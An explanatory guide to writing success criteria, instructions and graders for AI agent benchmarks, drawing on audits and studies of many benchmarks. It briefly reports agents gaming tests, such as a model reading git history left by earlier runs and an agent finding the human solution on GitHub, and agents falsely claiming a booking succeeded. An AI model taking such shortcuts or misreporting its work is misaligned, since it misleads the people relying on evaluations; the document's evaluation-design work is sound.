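# Designing Well-Defined Success Criteria for Realistic AI Agent Tasks

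## What it means for an agent's task to have a success criterion

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a company's software. Developers and researchers test an agent by giving it a job in a working digital environment and checking whether it did the job. Each of these tests is a task, and a collection of tasks scored in a common way is a benchmark. Each task needs a success criterion, the condition that the agent's work must meet to count as done.

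In older tests of AI models, the success criterion was so simple that few people had to think about it. A multiple-choice question has an answer key, and a few lines of code can mark ten thousand answers by checking whether each one matches the key. The key may contain mistakes, but it is always clear what counts as a match.

Compare that with an invented job, booking one seat from Boston to Denver on Friday for less than $400. An agent could start on the airline's own site or on a comparison site, sort by price or by departure time, and pick another flight if its first choice is full. A huge number of action sequences lead to a good booking. There can also be more than one good booking, because if three flights that day cost less than $400, a seat on any of them does the job. A seat for $412 doesn't count, and neither does a seat on Saturday. It's less clear whether the job is done if the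 agent books a second seat by accident, or if it makes the correct booking but also cancels the customer's hotel to free up money on the card. Somebody has to decide in advance which of these results count as a finished job, and then find a way to check for them.

### From instruction to verdict

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. It begins with the instruction, the written description of what the agent should achieve. In the flight task, the instruction is the sentence about Boston, Denver, Friday and $400. The agent works in an environment made up of files, programs, accounts and data. For the flight task, the environment might be a copy of an airline's website, with a database of seats and fares and a customer account that has a payment card on file.

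The agent then takes a step, such as opening a page, and reads the result before choosing the next one. It may take dozens of steps before it stops or reaches a limit. Software around the model, called the agent harness or scaffold, passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that a test of "an agent" always measures the model and the harness together. The transcript records everything the agent did and saw during the run. The end state is the condition of the environment when the agent stops.

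The last part is the grader, which decides whether the agent succeeded by applying the success criterion to the end state, the transcript or both. The grader can be a program, another AI model or a person, and one task can have several graders. In the simplest case, the verdict is "success" or "failure". Since an agent may act differently each time, testers usually run the same task more than once.

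The agent's closing message is part of the transcript, and it may be false. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that finishes with "Your flight has been booked". Whether it booked anything depends on whether a reservation exists in the environment's database. A grader that reads only the closing message will pass any agent that confidently claims success. A web page can also mislead a grader, so WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, includes checks for an order in the site's own records as well as checks on what the page displays. When the task is to write an answer or a letter for a customer, the grader has to judge the text. But if the letter mentions a new booking, the grader still has to check the database for it.

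Deciding how much the agent's route should count is harder. Anthropic advises testers to grade what the agent produced rather than the route it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. However, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that a final state may look correct even though the agent broke a constraint along the way. These positions can be reconciled. A rule about the route belongs in the success criterion if it is part of the job, such as asking the customer before charging the card, but not if it is only the task author's habit, such as sorting flights by price.

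Even the result can be open to argument. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, once found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a booking problem from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The grader marked its solution as a failure, but Anthropic thinks the solution was better for the user than the expected one. That may well be true, but whether the grade was unfair depends on whose interests the task was meant to serve, since the airline might object to a loophole that would please the traveller. The task's author has to settle this before the run because the grader can only apply the criterion it is given.

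### Two ways to be wrong, and two conditions

A verdict is a false pass if it accepts work that does not do the job, and a false fail if it rejects work that does. False passes raise the score and false fails lower it, so in a large benchmark they can partly cancel out, and the average may look plausible even though many of the verdicts are wrong.

False fails can lower a score substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers then found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, ambiguous instructions, and tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Some of the 53-point gain came from the new harness rather than from correcting false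 fails, but the first score still badly understated the model's ability.

A perfect grader would not solve the whole problem, because testers usually want to know about an agent's ability, and a correct verdict on one piece of work can still mislead them about that. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, therefore set out two conditions. Each is an "if and only if":

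- Task validity: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test.
- Outcome validity: the grader says "success" if and only if the agent completed the task.

Together they form a chain:

ability ⇔ completed task ⇔ verdict of success

If both links hold, a tester can infer from the verdict whether the agent has the ability. In practice, a capable agent will sometimes fail, which is one reason for repeated runs. Each "if and only if" contains two claims, so each link can fail in two ways. Four invented variations on the flight task illustrate these failures.

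Suppose a task is meant to test whether an agent can shop within a budget. Task validity fails if an agent without that ability can finish the task. For example, if the copied airline site has only one flight left on Friday, at $350, an agent that clicks on the first thing it sees will book it without comparing anything. Task validity also fails if a capable agent cannot finish the task, for example because the card on the customer's account expired last month and the payment page rejects it every time. The grader may correctly report a proper booking in the first case and none in the second, but neither result shows whether the agent can shop within a budget.

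Shortcuts like the first one occur in practice. On some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (a saved record of changes to files) left by earlier runs.

Outcome validity fails when a grader's verdict doesn't match whether the agent completed the task. A grader that looks for a Friday reservation in the customer's name but doesn't check the price will give a false pass to an agent that spent $650. If the grader instead requires the specific flight number the task author had in mind, it will give a false fail to an agent that found a seat on another flight for $310.

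It is not always clear which of the two conditions a fault violates. An agent that does nothing passes some of the tasks in τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench. Zhu and colleagues treat this fault as a breach of task validity in one part of their paper and of outcome-validity checks in another. The distinction is still useful for repairs, since some faults call for a change to the instruction or the environment and others for a change to the grader.

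### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a list of concrete checks, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They first collected 78 benchmarks. Some came from the announcements and technical reports that eight large AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published for new models between January 2024 and March 2025, and others had won awards at academic venues. Most were sets of straightforward questions or short programming exercises. The researchers classed 25 as "agentic", meaning that the tasks require multistep reasoning or running commands, and went on to study a set of 17. They drew the checks from good and bad practice in those 17, faults that other researchers had already documented, the literature in fields such as software testing, and their own experience of building benchmarks.

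The first of the checklist's three parts covers task validity, with ten checks on the tools, the environment and how the developers built the task. They include whether the setup clears data left over from the previous task, whether the agent can access the correct answers, and whether an automatic solver proves the task possible. The second part covers outcome validity, and which checks apply depends on what the agent produces and how the grader judges it. For instance, a grader that searches an answer for a phrase has to recognize when the word "not" negates it. A grader that compares end states has to allow for every state that a successful agent could reach, and also check the things that the agent should have left alone.

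The third part has 13 checks on reporting, including open data and code, statistical significance and comparison with baselines. Zhu and colleagues include it because they accept that developers cannot always remove every fault, especially where an AI model or a set of software tests does the grading. When a fault remains, they want developers to describe it and estimate its effect on the score.

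They then applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks, choosing popular open-source ones that together covered the range of abilities and grading methods. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The developers of eight had not acknowledged weaknesses in their design or implementation. The researchers estimate that such flaws can overstate or understate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

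Seven out of ten is a high count, but missing a single check is enough to put a benchmark among the seven. In the score table on the checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, one benchmark with flawed task validity still scores 90 out of 100 for that part. Five of the ten fall short on both conditions, and only one meets both. Each check is worth one point, so a fault that affects a handful of tasks lowers the score as much as one that affects them all. The count therefore shows that faults are common, but it says much less about how badly they distort any given benchmark's results. It also describes popular benchmarks as they stood in early 2025, and Zhu and colleagues note that later revisions may give different results.

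Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem has continued. Dong and colleagues reviewed the transcripts of 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, using two AI models and, for 104 of the runs, two groups of people as well. They judged 23 of the verdicts wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of those runs, the agent had completed the task but the grader had rejected its work. In the other seven, the task was broken and no agent could have completed it. These errors correspond to one direction of each condition. The audit could not detect errors in the opposite direction, because the researchers sampled only recorded failures, which cannot include false passes. In December 2026, *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) still described flaws in both kinds of validity as frequent across widely used agent benchmarks.

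Some developers now assess their own benchmarks in these terms. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse and visualise scientific data, comes with a study of its task validity and outcome validity. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies all three parts of the checklist and reports one main gap, the lack of a comparison with human researchers. These self-assessments are weaker evidence than an outside audit.

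### What depends on the verdicts

AI laboratories use test scores when they decide what to release. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), OpenAI runs a suite of evaluations on a model before deployment and compares the results with preset performance levels that indicate the model may have reached a higher risk tier, for example in cyberattacks. If the risk remaining after safeguards is too high, OpenAI deploys the model only if it can add safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The company also consults experts and considers how robust the evaluation methods were.

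Whether false passes or false fails do more harm depends on the decision the test informs. In a test for dangerous abilities, a false fail can make a model capable of breaking into well-defended systems look harmless, while a false pass raises a needless alarm. In a test of whether an agent can handle customers' bookings, a false pass lets a bad system through. OpenAI acknowledged in an audit of a coding benchmark that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

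*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) observes that companies also use evaluation results to decide whether to withdraw a system or give it more autonomy. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but it offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain.

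## Choosing a real job and deciding what to simplify

A task author first has to choose a job, and some jobs are much easier to turn into a test than others. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer telling an agent "this crashes on empty input—fix it". The request works because the two share a context. The agent can open the program and look at the error, and the programmer will recognize a good fix when she sees one. If she changes her mind partway through, she can send another message.

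A tester can't rely on any of that. A comparison of two agents is fair only if both start from the same files and get the same information. The instruction has to contain every requirement that the grader will enforce, and the result has to be something the grader can check the same way each time. The programmer can wait until she sees the fix to decide whether empty input should return an empty list or show an error message, but the task's author has to decide beforehand. With that decision written in, the instruction no longer looks much like what the programmer typed.

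Every task is therefore a simplified version of a job. Some simplifications are harmless, but others remove the part that made the job hard.

### How test tasks differ from real requests

Most of the measurements come from programming. The best-known programming benchmarks are the SWE-bench family, which give an agent a bug report or feature request from a public software project on GitHub, along with the project's code, and run software tests on the agent's changes.

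Kim and colleagues compared 1,229 problem statements from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. The requests came from SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 working sessions. The researchers kept only the first request of each session and dropped those that contained no programming task. They had a language model sort the contents of each text into categories, such as the problem itself, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce a bug. They found that 88% of the real requests contained little or nothing beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems.

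To test whether this matters, the researchers rewrote 381 of the benchmark problems to resemble real requests, without changing the underlying task or the reference fix. They then ran seven models on both versions, three times each. Every model solved fewer of the realistic versions, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell the most, from 53.9% to 45.9%. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, although it finished only half a point ahead of the next model.

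A second experiment, on four of the models, shows where the loss comes from. Casual wording had no consistent effect when the information stayed the same. For bug fixes, removing the reproduction steps, the details of the user's system and other minor details lowered performance by a combined 1.8 points, and no single removal caused a statistically significant drop. Removing the desired behaviour lowered performance by another 8.0 points. For feature requests, removing the reason for wanting the feature lowered performance by 3.4 points on average, though the effect was clear for only one of the four models.

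A task author can apparently tidy up the tone of a request, or drop much of its paperwork, without changing the difficulty much. Changing the statement of what should happen matters more, because it is the success criterion in the user's own words. Only about 5% of the real requests included this kind of high-value information. Adding it makes the task easier than the original job, but leaving it out may result in a grader that enforces a requirement nobody asked for.

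That second danger may also account for part of the 6.4-point fall, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that benchmarks overestimate how well models do in practice. The standard for success stayed the same while the requests got shorter, so some of the new failures may be false fails, in which an agent chose a sensible reading of a vague request and the tests expected a different one. A real user could also have answered a question or corrected the agent in a second message, which the experiment did not allow. The seven models did not include the strongest coding models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, so the fall may be larger or smaller for those.

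### A job that somebody does

Bug reports are a convenient starting point, but authors can start elsewhere. In *Good Benchmarks*, Ivan Bercovich (2026), a contributor to the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, sets a stricter test for choosing a task. There must be a real situation in which a person is paid to do the job, and a professional must recognise the task as part of their work, so being an interesting puzzle isn't enough. Most of the first Terminal-Bench tasks were things a contributor had once had to do at work.

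METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead wanted to know whether agents were becoming dangerous. Its *Desiderata*, a GPT-4-era guide for outside task writers, calls for tasks where success would be alarming or failure would be reassuring. (METR has since paused the bounty programme that the guide served.) The tasks need not be paid work, and one suggestion is to set up a phishing site that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange. Yet the guide also prefers natural tasks to elaborate ones. It suggests replacing an International Mathematics Olympiad exam with a difficult bug from somebody's own programming project, because the Olympiad may be a poor measure of real-world ability.

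According to METR, much of the difficulty in many tasks should ideally come from mundane obstacles, such as broken software installations, messy data, unhelpful search results and the need to keep track of information, rather than from a tricky puzzle. A task writer who removes all of these obstacles may leave only the clever step, which could be the easiest part for the model. The opposite mistake is to make an easy job artificially hard. Bercovich describes task writers who remove words from a working instruction until the agent fails, which only produces a task that is missing a necessary fact.

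### Existing records or a task written for the test

A job taken from existing records comes with proof that somebody needed it, and often with a finished solution, but nobody designed it for testing. OpenAI points out that people write issues and proposed code changes to work with each other, often over a long exchange, so the description, the final code and the software tests may not fit together as one self-contained task. Audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro found many tasks with this problem.

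A second weakness of public records is that the answer may be public too. METR rules out tasks whose solutions are on the internet, because a model may have memorised them in training. An agent with internet access can also look the answer up. In 2025, METR tested an agent on issues from two open-source projects and had to discard several runs because the agent had found the human programmer's solution on GitHub.

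Some builders now use private or semi-private records of people working with agents. *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of office, coding and web tasks reconstructed from such sessions, has human reviewers check every candidate task. They reject it if one of its requirements comes only from what the original agent did later. For instance, if that agent happened to draw a bar chart, the new task can't require one unless the user had asked for it. The reviewers also check that the agent will have all the files it needs and that nothing produced after the chosen starting point reveals the solution.

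However, a session in the log may not match a single job. A developer can ask for one feature over three sessions, or for three unrelated things in one session. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) instead uses a "work episode" with a single goal as its unit, and merges the requirements the developer revealed during the episode into one complete specification. The job is still real, but the specification doesn't preserve how the developer asked for it.

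An author who writes a task from scratch can avoid most of these repairs by first deciding what the agent must deliver and how to check it. For *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of 191 long tasks in fields such as finance, engineering and forensics, people wrote 106 tasks this way. They worked backwards from a checkable result to the steps that lead to it, with some steps depending on the results of others. They also had to list every acceptable answer and show that a reference solution works from the materials the agent can see. This method risks producing jobs that exist only because they are easy to check. The demand for a paid professional is meant to prevent this.

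A good compromise is a problem the task's author has solved at work but never published. Bercovich thinks people constantly overlook these problems, even though anyone who spends a few hours a week on a hard problem already has a supply of tasks.

### A live service or a frozen copy

If the job involves a website, the task author can send the agent to the real site or build a copy that never changes. METR and Bercovich both favour the copy, because a live site may remove a feature or shut down, which would change the task between one month's test and the next. METR recommends running imitation services on the test machine and supplying saved documentation or archived pages where the agent needs to look things up. For the same reason, METR replaced a task about getting around ChatGPT's safeguards with one about an open model on a local machine, since OpenAI could update the model underlying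 ChatGPT at any time.

Safety can also be a reason to simplify a task. METR has a hard requirement that agents do nothing dangerous, illegal or unethical in the real world, so instead of breaking into a live website, the agent might have to find and fix the weakness in a local copy.

But a copy contains only the obstacles that its builder thought of. The case for using the real setting is strongest when the goal is to test whether an agent can handle the obstacles found there, as in the first experiment of CRUX, a project that tests agents on long jobs in real settings. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes how an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable intervention by a person, after it forgot where certain credentials were stored. An imitation App Store could not have shown that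 the real one would accept the app.

A single success of that kind shows that an agent can do the job, but it can't give a reliable success rate or a fair comparison with an agent that tries six months later under different store rules. Such a success also has effects outside the test, and the researchers warn that app stores should prepare for agents that submit spam in bulk. They recommend rehearsing the test, watching it in real time and recording each human intervention, which takes far more labour than restarting a frozen copy.

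### One request or a conversation

Most coding benchmarks give the agent one message and grade the result. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) examines how people really use these agents, based on 4,782 sessions of software engineers using programming tools from JetBrains, where the three researchers work. Half of the sessions (50.9%) contained a single user message, so a test with one request isn't unrealistic in itself. A third contained three or more, and the researchers concentrated on these.

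Requests in the longer sessions differ from benchmark tasks. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but only about 45% of the messages in the long JetBrains sessions. In the other messages, users ask the agent to explain code, plan a change, review work or run something, and they switch between such requests as they go. A language model sorted the requests into 16 types. Three models agreed on 76.1% of the labels, so the percentages are approximate, but the difference is much too large for labelling errors alone to explain.

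The researchers then sorted the messages in three public collections of coding sessions and found a different pattern in each. They conclude that no coding benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that its makers should name the intended use, measure how those users behave, and match the test to that behavior. Together, the two studies of real requests support this conclusion. First messages in the JetBrains sessions average 31 words, while the SWE-chat requests that Kim and colleagues kept average 1,427 characters, probably a couple of hundred words. The two teams filtered their data differently, but a benchmark that copied the message length of one set would still be unrealistic for the other.

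Slinko and colleagues also propose a way to score the match. They compare the benchmark with the target users on three distributions: how long the sessions are (L), what types of request they contain (T), and which type follows which (R). For each one they compute a similarity S between 0 and 1, defined as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The alignment score is the geometric mean of the three, scaled to 100:

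score = 100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3)

The three terms are multiplied, so a complete mismatch on any one makes the score zero. A high score shows that the pattern of requests is right, but not whether the tasks are sound.

In a pilot, the researchers split the problem statements of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three consecutive messages each and left the final tests unchanged. Adding questions about the code, in numbers and positions chosen to resemble the JetBrains sessions, raised the alignment score from 59.6 to 77.8. Splitting the statement roughly doubled the cost of running the four tested models but didn't consistently raise or lower the share of tasks they solved. This suggests that a conversation can change the effort a task takes even when it barely changes whether the agent succeeds, though with three runs per condition and no significance tests, the pilot can't exclude a modest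 effect on success.

The split messages follow a script, so every agent receives the same words regardless of what it does, whereas real users react to the agent's work. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a second language model plays the developer. It opens with an incomplete request, looks at the agent's plan and files, and reveals further requirements through its feedback. This tests whether an agent can find out what a user wants, which a script can't do. But the tester has to trust the simulated developer, which may tell two agents different things. If it never mentions a requirement that the grader enforces, the agent fails through no fault of its own.

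An easier way to include a change of mind is to script it in advance. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which covers jobs such as travel booking, customer service and office work, tests how agents cope with one explicit correction of information during the task. It also tests how they handle an inconclusive reply to an action that changes something, as when a payment page times out without showing whether the payment went through. Real conversations are messier, but scripting the change lets the task's author know the correct end state.

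### One large problem or many small deliverables

Real jobs are often long, but a long test task with a single verdict at the end can hide what the agent is able to do. METR gives the example of an agent that can do 95 of a task's 100 parts. If it gets stuck on an early part, it fails the whole task, and when a later model learns that one part, the score may jump for that reason alone. METR therefore wants at most one large hard step in each task, and suggests splitting a long task wherever it falls naturally into two.

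An agent can also fail often at a job made only of easy steps. If a job has 20 independent steps and the agent gets each one right 97% of the time, it will complete all 20 in only 0.97^20, or about 54%, of its runs. A tester who sees that score might think the job is difficult, although every step is easy. Bercovich calls such tasks too wide, and prefers a single substantial problem to many small deliverables. If an agent reaches 90 subgoals and misses five, he suggests asking whether those five are the hard ones, and whether the task could consist of them alone.

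This advice has a limit, since holding a long process together is a skill that people pay for. An event planner who does each step well but forgets what was agreed in the first week is bad at the job. Bercovich accepts long chains when the task is meant to test coordination. The links then need to be ones that could occur in a real job, such as a budget that depends on an earlier price comparison. METR's example of a bad link is a first task that yields a password for decrypting the instructions to the second.

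### A checkable slice or the whole job

The last simplification is usually the largest. Much professional work produces something no program can grade, such as a report or a design, so the task author has to cut the job down to a part with a definite answer or find another way to judge the whole result.

Two of METR's substitutions differ in how much of the original task they keep. In the first, an investigator has to answer a yes-or-no question from digital evidence. An agent could guess the answer, so METR changes the task to finding a randomly generated ten-character string, which keeps the investigation and changes only the form of the answer. In the second, METR replaces building a video game for people, which someone would have to try out by hand, with building a payment system that has to pass automated tests. That is a reasonable task, but it doesn't measure whether an agent can make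 an enjoyable game.

*VADE* (2026) presents a system for generating tasks from professional sources. According to the paper, builders who can't verify a task by running something tend to reduce it to a multiple-choice question, a single figure from a set of documents, or an answer fixed by a database of linked facts. Others keep the full written work but compare it with a reference answer produced by the same process as the task, so an error in that process can affect both. VADE also keeps the complete analysis, but tries to avoid this problem by having the reference reproduced independently from the original sources. Agreement between the two derivations makes a mistake in the reference less likely, though a third analyst might still reach a defensible conclusion by another route.

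METR has tried to measure how much a slice leaves out in software, where automatic tests check whether code works and a project's maintainers also care about how it is written. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the tests that the human programmer had written for the same issue in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. The researchers then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that the projects could have accepted none of them as they stood.

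Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. None of the four included adequate tests, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring each one up to standard. This is a rough estimate on a tiny sample, by researchers who were not the original programmers. Both projects have unusually high standards, and METR had chosen issues with good tests, which may be more clearly defined than ordinary work.

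The same organisation made a larger comparison in March 2026, this time with active maintainers as reviewers. Four maintainers from three projects judged 296 code changes by five models on 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of these. The researchers divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below those of the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

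The agents in that comparison date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the most recent model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for current agents. The researchers also cautioned that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer whose work is rejected gets comments and tries again, and that better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The finding is less informative about the limits of the models' ability and mainly shows that code can pass the tests without meeting the maintainers' other requirements.

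These results support both sides of a long-running disagreement about subjective grading. Bercovich would reject any task whose grading is subjective, such as "make this game more fun". On this view, a verdict is useful only if it reliably separates right from wrong and stays the same over hundreds of repetitions. METR's task guide likewise asks for automatic scoring and recommends avoiding language models as graders where possible, because nobody can test them on every case. The 68% is a good argument for this position, because if experienced maintainers reject a third of the changes their own projects once accepted, a single expert's opinion is an unreliable basis for comparing two agents.

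The opposing view is that a benchmark built only from checkable work leaves out most of what makes work valuable, and so predictably overstates what AI can do. METR suggested in 2025 that models may become best at the kind of job that is easiest to test, because developers train them partly by rewarding answers that a program can verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are especially concerned about forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research, because most of the tests behind these forecasts measure easily verified work.

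*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a CRUX experiment from August 2026 in which agents received the central question of an unpublished research paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agents' work. In both cases so far, the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the question, and the graders rejected their papers. These graders understood the problem better than almost any outside reviewer could, but they also had their own answer in mind. Two cases are also too few to establish a general success rate.

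METR's latest results also suggest that models still do poorly on some open-ended tasks, even though some of their abilities continue to improve exponentially. Its capability update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more open-ended tasks than its earlier test suite. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

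An author should choose between these positions based on the claim that the score has to support. A checkable slice of the job is enough to compare how often two agents write working code, and human judgment would only add noise. Supporting the claim that an agent can take over a programmer's job requires somebody to judge the rest of the work as well. GDPval, a benchmark of professional work products, relies on expert judgment for this reason. An author can also grade the same job both ways, as METR did, by running automatic tests on every attempt and paying experts to review a sample of the attempts.

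## Writing the instruction

The task author writes the instruction after choosing a job and deciding what to simplify. The instruction should generally describe the required end result completely and leave the method to the agent.

People who prompt AI models every day tend to break this rule out of habit. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) points out that prompt writers repeat things, add examples and give hints to help a model succeed, while a test is meant to find out whether the model can succeed. The paper compares a good instruction to an interview question for a very senior engineer, who should not need hints.

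One of his own tasks asked an agent to install Windows XP on a virtual machine. The instruction specified the location of the installation disc, where to create the virtual hard disk, the name of the administrator account and the port for viewing the screen remotely. It also required the machine to be running at the login screen when the agent finished. It gave no method, although the agent had to build a custom installation disc that would answer every pop-up window in advance. The hard disk's location and the account name are part of the result, because anyone checking the work needs to know where to look.

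### The two-expert test

Bercovich suggests checking whether the description is complete by imagining two experts who read only the instruction and each write a grader for it. If the task is well specified, any solution that passes one expert's grader will also pass the other's.

In the invented flight task with its $400 limit, an agent might book a $385 fare that comes with a compulsory $25 booking fee. One expert's grader might check only the fare and pass the booking, while the other's adds up the card payments, gets $410, and fails it. Adding "in total" to the instruction would make clear that the limit includes the fee. The author would probably never have noticed the gap by rereading the instruction, since they already know which price they meant.

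Anthropic recommends a slightly different version, in which two experts in the field independently reach the same verdict on a piece of work. Writing a grader is harder than judging existing work because the experts have to decide about solutions that nobody has produced yet.

Few authors can hire two experts for every task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used a cheaper check when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro. After one engineer corrected an instruction, a second engineer wrote the code from the new text alone, without having seen the original task or the reference solution. The researchers kept the correction only if that code passed the hidden tests. This check shows that a competent reader can write passing code from the instruction, but not that every correct solution would pass.

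No instruction can state everything, so the experts also have to agree on what a reader may take for granted. Bercovich mentions an AI reviewer that called an instruction insufficient because a test made the obviously fair assumption that a person was less than three metres tall. Harder cases arise when a reviewer calls a task underspecified and its author replies that the missing detail is standard in the field. Bercovich's answer is to make the author cite an authoritative source for the convention.

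### Instructions that leave too much out

An instruction is underspecified if it omits something that the grader requires and a competent reader could not infer. Anthropic's example is a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check one particular location. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an instruction to "sort the records" whose test accepts only descending order by a second field that the instruction never names. Hidden tests for software can also require function names that the agent cannot know.

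Sometimes the instruction and the grader contradict each other. According to Anthropic, several METR tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored the target.

Wang and colleagues think that experts are especially prone to such omissions because they take critical context for granted. Having writers review their own instructions doesn't seem to be enough. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found underspecified instructions in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (25.7%), although the benchmark's creators had written the instructions from scratch and reviewed them. The audit counted a requirement as ambiguous if the instruction did not state it and most of the models that had passed the task skipped it. This definition is broader than the one above because it can include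 requirements that the benchmark's grader never enforced.

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026), a study of computer-aided design, shows how much trouble one ambiguous sentence can cause. The researchers had agents write code that builds mechanical parts, such as flanges and brackets, from specifications. A program then graded each part by measuring it. The researchers had taken care to match every requirement in the 13 specifications to at least one measurement. To check the program's grading, they gave 81 of the agents' parts to a practising mechanical engineer, who judged them against the specifications without seeing the program's results.

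The engineer and the grader agreed on 82.7% of the parts. Their κ, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.64, short of the researchers' target of 0.8. Ten of the 14 disagreements came from a single task, an L-shaped bracket with a 60 × 40 mm base and an 8 mm wall. The grader assumed that the wall stood inside the base, making the bracket 40 mm deep, while the engineer assumed that it was attached to the outside, making the bracket 48 mm deep. On the 62 parts from the other tasks, κ was 0.87.

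The researchers argue that the grader's reading follows standard practice, and they may be right, but a practising engineer read the specification the other way. The ambiguity also affected their main result, the number of faulty parts that agents had declared finished. The bracket accounted for 13 of the 31 such cases in the main experiment, and the engineer would have passed nine of those 13. The evidence is limited because it comes from one engineer, who was also a co-author, and because the researchers removed the bracket after seeing the disagreements. They report the missed target openly.

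Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, found the same kind of fault in coding tasks at Meta. Their system builds tasks from code changes that the company's programmers have already made. The agent receives the title and summary of a change, and a model judge (a language model used as a grader) compares the agent's code with the programmers' code. Three experts reviewed a sample of 30 tasks, one expert per task, and rated 40 of 58 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and five wrong.

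In all five wrong verdicts, the judge failed an agent for not reproducing details of the original code that the task description had omitted, such as the permitted values of a setting or the priorities of items in a list. Most of the arguable verdicts followed the same pattern. The experts also rated six of the 30 tasks as poor, four because they were unclear or underspecified and two because they specified too much. The experts could see the judge's reasoning while rating its verdicts, which may have made them too lenient, so there may have been more than five wrong verdicts.

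In both studies, the missing information mostly produced false fails. This makes sense, because a grader built around one answer rejects other reasonable answers.

### Instructions that say too much

An author who adds detail to fix an instruction can add too much. An overspecified instruction dictates the method or steps when only the result matters. Dan and colleagues found an example in a task from tutanota, an open-source software project. The instruction told the agent to change the error handling around a particular line in a particular function, which was most of the solution. The repaired version describes only the required behaviour, so the agent has to find out where to make the change. When the encryption library reports an error, the application must turn it into an error of its own, which another part of the program then converts into a message that the key is no longer valid.

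Their rule for such repairs is that the instruction must state any behaviour a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution implements it. The researchers discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the original programmer happened to write the code, because a complete instruction would have given the solution away.

Among the 480 tasks that the engineers repaired or discarded, the main fault was an unstated requirement in 141 and a leaked solution in 22. Reviewers also seem to find it harder to recognise an instruction that says too much than one that says too little. The engineers checked and dismissed the complaints about 45 tasks, and 26 of those complaints were about leaked solutions.

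Long formatting rules can also make an agent fail a task after solving the problem, for example because it put a dollar sign in a field that should have held a bare number. Bercovich calls this clerical difficulty. Formatting matters in real work, and a task author may want to test it. But if half the instruction explains how to arrange the output, a low score may only show that agents make clerical slips. A simpler output format usually avoids this.

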